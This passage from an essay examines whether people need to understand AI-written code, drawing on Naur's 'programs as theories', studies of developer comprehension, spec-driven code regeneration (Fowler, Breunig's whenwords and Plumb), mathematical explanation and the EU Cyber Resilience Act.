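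Knowledge of the code is most useful when an unwritten assumption turns out to be false. If a function has a written precondition that its input must be sorted, an engineer who sees wrong results knows to check the input. When a proved function in the distributed system Verdi ran out of memory, its specification contained no clue to the cause, but someone who knew how the function worked could have guessed it quickly.

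### Programs as theories

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their *theory* of it. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify why it is written as it is, and see how best to fit in an unplanned change. Naur counted specifications as secondary products, along with code and manuals, so he would not have considered reading a specification enough.

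In one of his examples, a second team wanted to extend a compiler to a slightly larger language, and the original team gave them annotated code, full documentation and advice. In several major cases, the second team proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. The original team spotted these cases instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original team's advice. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

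Naur's other example is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. Programmers who had worked on it for years found faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated code. Other groups had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems that the experienced programmers could easily solve.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and giving useful results. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. His two cases can't establish that, and AI gives some reason to doubt it. While attacking lean-zip, Claude found an overflow in Lean's runtime without help from the people who wrote the runtime.

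The compiler example is harder to dismiss. Naur points out that there are usually many correct ways to make a change, and that some of them damage the program's structure. All of them could be proved correct, so a program could meet its specification after every change and still become steadily harder to change.

### What developers understand of AI-written code

The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term *cognitive debt* for the understanding that developers don't gain when they work fast but may need later. According to the definition that Willison (2026) quotes, they may no longer know what a program is supposed to do, how it carries out their intentions or how to change it. Storey (2026) warns that this loss tends not to show up as failed builds or bugs.

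People who read specifications carefully should still know what the program is supposed to do, but they deliberately give up knowing how it works. Many developers already do this. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 93% said that AI had solved a problem for them that they then didn't understand.

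*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the effect with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Participants each received three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one alone, solved one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made program for the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

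| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The comparison with the unseen program is slightly unfair because that program contained five errors and the other programs had four. Still, that row is the closest to the situation of an engineer who first opens unread code after a failure.

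Writing a program with AI took 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with nearly 25 without it. This saved far more time than participants later lost looking for errors, although they also missed more errors. Part of the advantage of writing alone came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in programs they wrote alone, but only 34% in the AI-assisted ones. That advantage would probably shrink after a few months, once the programmer forgot the details.

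In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
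|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if someone changed it in this way? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users did little better than chance on the first question. That hardly matters to someone who never meant to read the code, but not knowing what a piece of code is for makes a fault harder to trace. In a second task, all the students added features to their games using only the chatbot for help, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users had started with better code but understood it less, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

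AI help can also stop people from acquiring skills they need to supervise it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 17%, or two grade points, lower on a later quiz. How they used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Developers who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged 65 to 86%, depending on their approach, while those who relied on it more heavily averaged 24 to 39%. But developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen the approaches with higher scores.

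In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues found no gain in understanding when 15 graduate students used an AI assistant to add features to an existing web application, although the students worked faster and passed more tests. All of them had already done a similar task in the same application without AI. That practice could have improved their understanding, so the study may hide some harm from the assistant.

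These experiments used small programs, and many participants were students. No participant had a precise specification of code they hadn't read, so the results show what people lose by not writing code, but not how much of that loss a good specification would make up for.

### Regenerating instead of repairing

Perhaps nobody needs to understand a component well enough to repair it. In *Immutable Infrastructure, Immutable Code*, Chad Fowler, a former chief technology officer of the company behind the to-do app Wunderlist, recommends changing the specification and having AI write the component again. He compares this to a change in how engineers maintained servers. They used to fix servers by hand, and after enough small fixes nobody knew exactly what state a server was in. They then began replacing servers with fresh copies built from a fixed recipe.

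At Wunderlist, Fowler let developers use any programming language they liked, provided the code was no more than "this big", which he showed by holding his fingers a few inches apart. If it crashed and nobody could fix it, someone could easily rewrite it. Now that AI lets people rewrite code with little effort, he thinks understanding an implementation is optional, as long as people understand its contract and expected behaviour.

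Naur would have partly agreed, since he thought a new team should usually discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, which would cost no more than reviving it. But the new team would build its own theory by writing the new program, and if an AI writes it instead, the team may end up with a working program and no theory.

Regeneration can nevertheless work without any explanation. Thompson adapted an evolved circuit to another part of its chip simply by evolving it further.

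Drew Breunig tried the idea with whenwords, a software library that turns a computer's record of a time into a phrase such as "five hours ago". The library consists of a specification, about 750 tests and a paragraph of instructions, with no code. An AI agent follows the instructions to write the code in whatever programming language the user wants. More than 1,000 people marked whenwords as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub, and some sent useful corrections, such as pointing out that a test contradicted the specification's rounding rule.

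In *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, Breunig (2026) says he was wrong to think of the specification and tests as ingredients and the code as the result. Writing the code raises questions that the specification doesn't answer, and a person or the AI has to decide them. Those decisions should go back into the specification and the tests, but people rarely do this because it feels like extra work when they are trying to move fast.

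A correction to the specification that fixes one implementation can break others. In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig (2026) imagines adding a line that prevents a bug in the Elixir version of whenwords. Someone then has to check that the line hasn't broken the versions that AI writes in Ruby, Python and every other language.

Breunig built a tool called Plumb to keep the specification, tests and code consistent. When a developer saves a set of changes, Plumb compares the new code with the old and reads the developer's conversations with the AI. It lists the decisions it finds and blocks the changes until the developer has reviewed the decisions. It then updates the specification and reports which requirements have no tests.

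Breunig has used Plumb to develop Plumb itself. He says it exposed some strange choices that the AI had made silently, and that its record of decisions helps him see why a piece of code exists. This record puts in writing some of what Naur thought only programmers could supply. However, Breunig has not tested Plumb on large projects, and he describes libraries without code as toys because nobody has proved them in use.

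### When regeneration fails

whenwords is an easy case because it stores nothing. Suppose a payment program records €50 as 5,000 cents. An AI writes a new version that works in euros and meets the same specification for transfers, but it reads the old record as €5,000. The specification must therefore fix the storage format, or someone must convert the old data. Fowler includes data among the things that have to survive a replacement. In *The Phoenix Primitives*, Fowler (2026) adds that when two teams' programs exchange data in a shared format, neither team can change the format alone.

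Users may also depend on the old program's quirks, as Hyrum's law predicts. Some quirks exist for a good reason that everyone has forgotten. A program might wait seven seconds before repeating a payment request because a bank once took six seconds to register the first one. If a new version waits only two seconds, some customers may pay twice.

Fowler first argued that knowledge which exists only in code is a risk, and that regenerating the code forces a team to write that knowledge down or accept that it wasn't essential. But a team can't write down what it doesn't know, and that knowledge may still be essential. An unexplained delay, for example, may prevent customers from being charged twice. In *The Implementation Remembers*, Fowler (2026) acknowledges that odd delays and checks are often "scar tissue" from past failures. A team that plans to regenerate old code should therefore first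 look for such oddities and work out which ones belong in the specification. AI can help with the search, but only if the team has kept the old code.

In an emergency, there may be no time to work out how a component works. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, asks how an on-call engineer will debug code at 2 a.m. if even the person who submitted it can't explain it. Regenerating the code from the same specification may reproduce the fault. Restoring the previous version helps if a recent change caused the problem, but not if a supplier has started sending data in a different format.

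Fowler proposes recording which specification and tests produced each version, and why the team replaced the last one. In his imagined incident, the record shows that the tests were older than the specification, which immediately suggests what went wrong. Such a record would not have explained Verdi's memory problem. An AI might find that kind of fault faster than a tired engineer, but if the component needs a new proof, the repair may still have to wait for it. Updating the proof of xv6 sometimes took hours.

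Teams can avoid some surprises by regenerating code only when they have a reason to. Google Labs suggests treating AI-written code as a *lockfile*, a saved record of earlier choices that keeps them the same the next time someone builds the program.

### When the explanation is the aim

Programmers mostly want to understand code so they can keep it working, but mathematicians often want an explanation for its own sake and because it leads to new results. For example, a proof checker can confirm that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4²), but a picture of square tiles shows why. Enlarging a 3-by-3 square of tiles to 4 by 4 takes 7 new tiles along two of its sides, and each further enlargement takes two more tiles than the last.

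The same idea works for cubes. Enlarging a 3-by-3-by-3 cube to 4 by 4 by 4 takes 64 − 27 = 37 new blocks. The blocks added at each size total 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, or 4³. Someone who knew only that a machine had checked the rule for squares would have no hint that the idea extends to cubes.

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a stand-in for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

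A checked proof is enough for someone who only needs to rely on the theorem, such as an engineer who uses a formula without knowing why it is true. But for many famous problems, the methods matter more than the answer. For example, mathematicians found new uses for Paul Cohen's technique of forcing, which they could not have learned from a certificate that his theorem was right.

People or other AIs can still learn the ideas in an unread proof, such as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as long as someone keeps the files. The same is true of programs, which is another reason not to delete old code when regenerating a component, as Kindel does.

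### Who answers for the result

Osmani insists that a person must take responsibility for code no matter how much of it an AI wrote. But a person can take responsibility for code without being able to explain it. A company can compensate customers for a fault it doesn't understand, but it can't assure them that the fault won't happen again.

*Questions and answers on AI and verification* (Meyer, 2026) includes a question from someone who attended Meyer's talk about whether AI-written programs that no human understands could ever comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for companies that sell software or devices containing it. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72. After a severe security incident, its final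 report must include the likely root cause or the type of threat.

Under the Act as adopted, most of the other duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, choose third-party components carefully, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Their technical documentation must describe how the parts of the software fit together, and the contracts between components could supply much of that description.

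None of these duties requires anyone to have read every line or be able to explain it, so the Act doesn't rule out unread code. But the manufacturer needs some way to trace a fault and fix it quickly, whether through its own engineers, outside specialists or AI. A proof can narrow the search: if it shows that a component can't write outside its own memory, for example, investigators can look first in the unproved code and the trusted base for the cause of a memory error.
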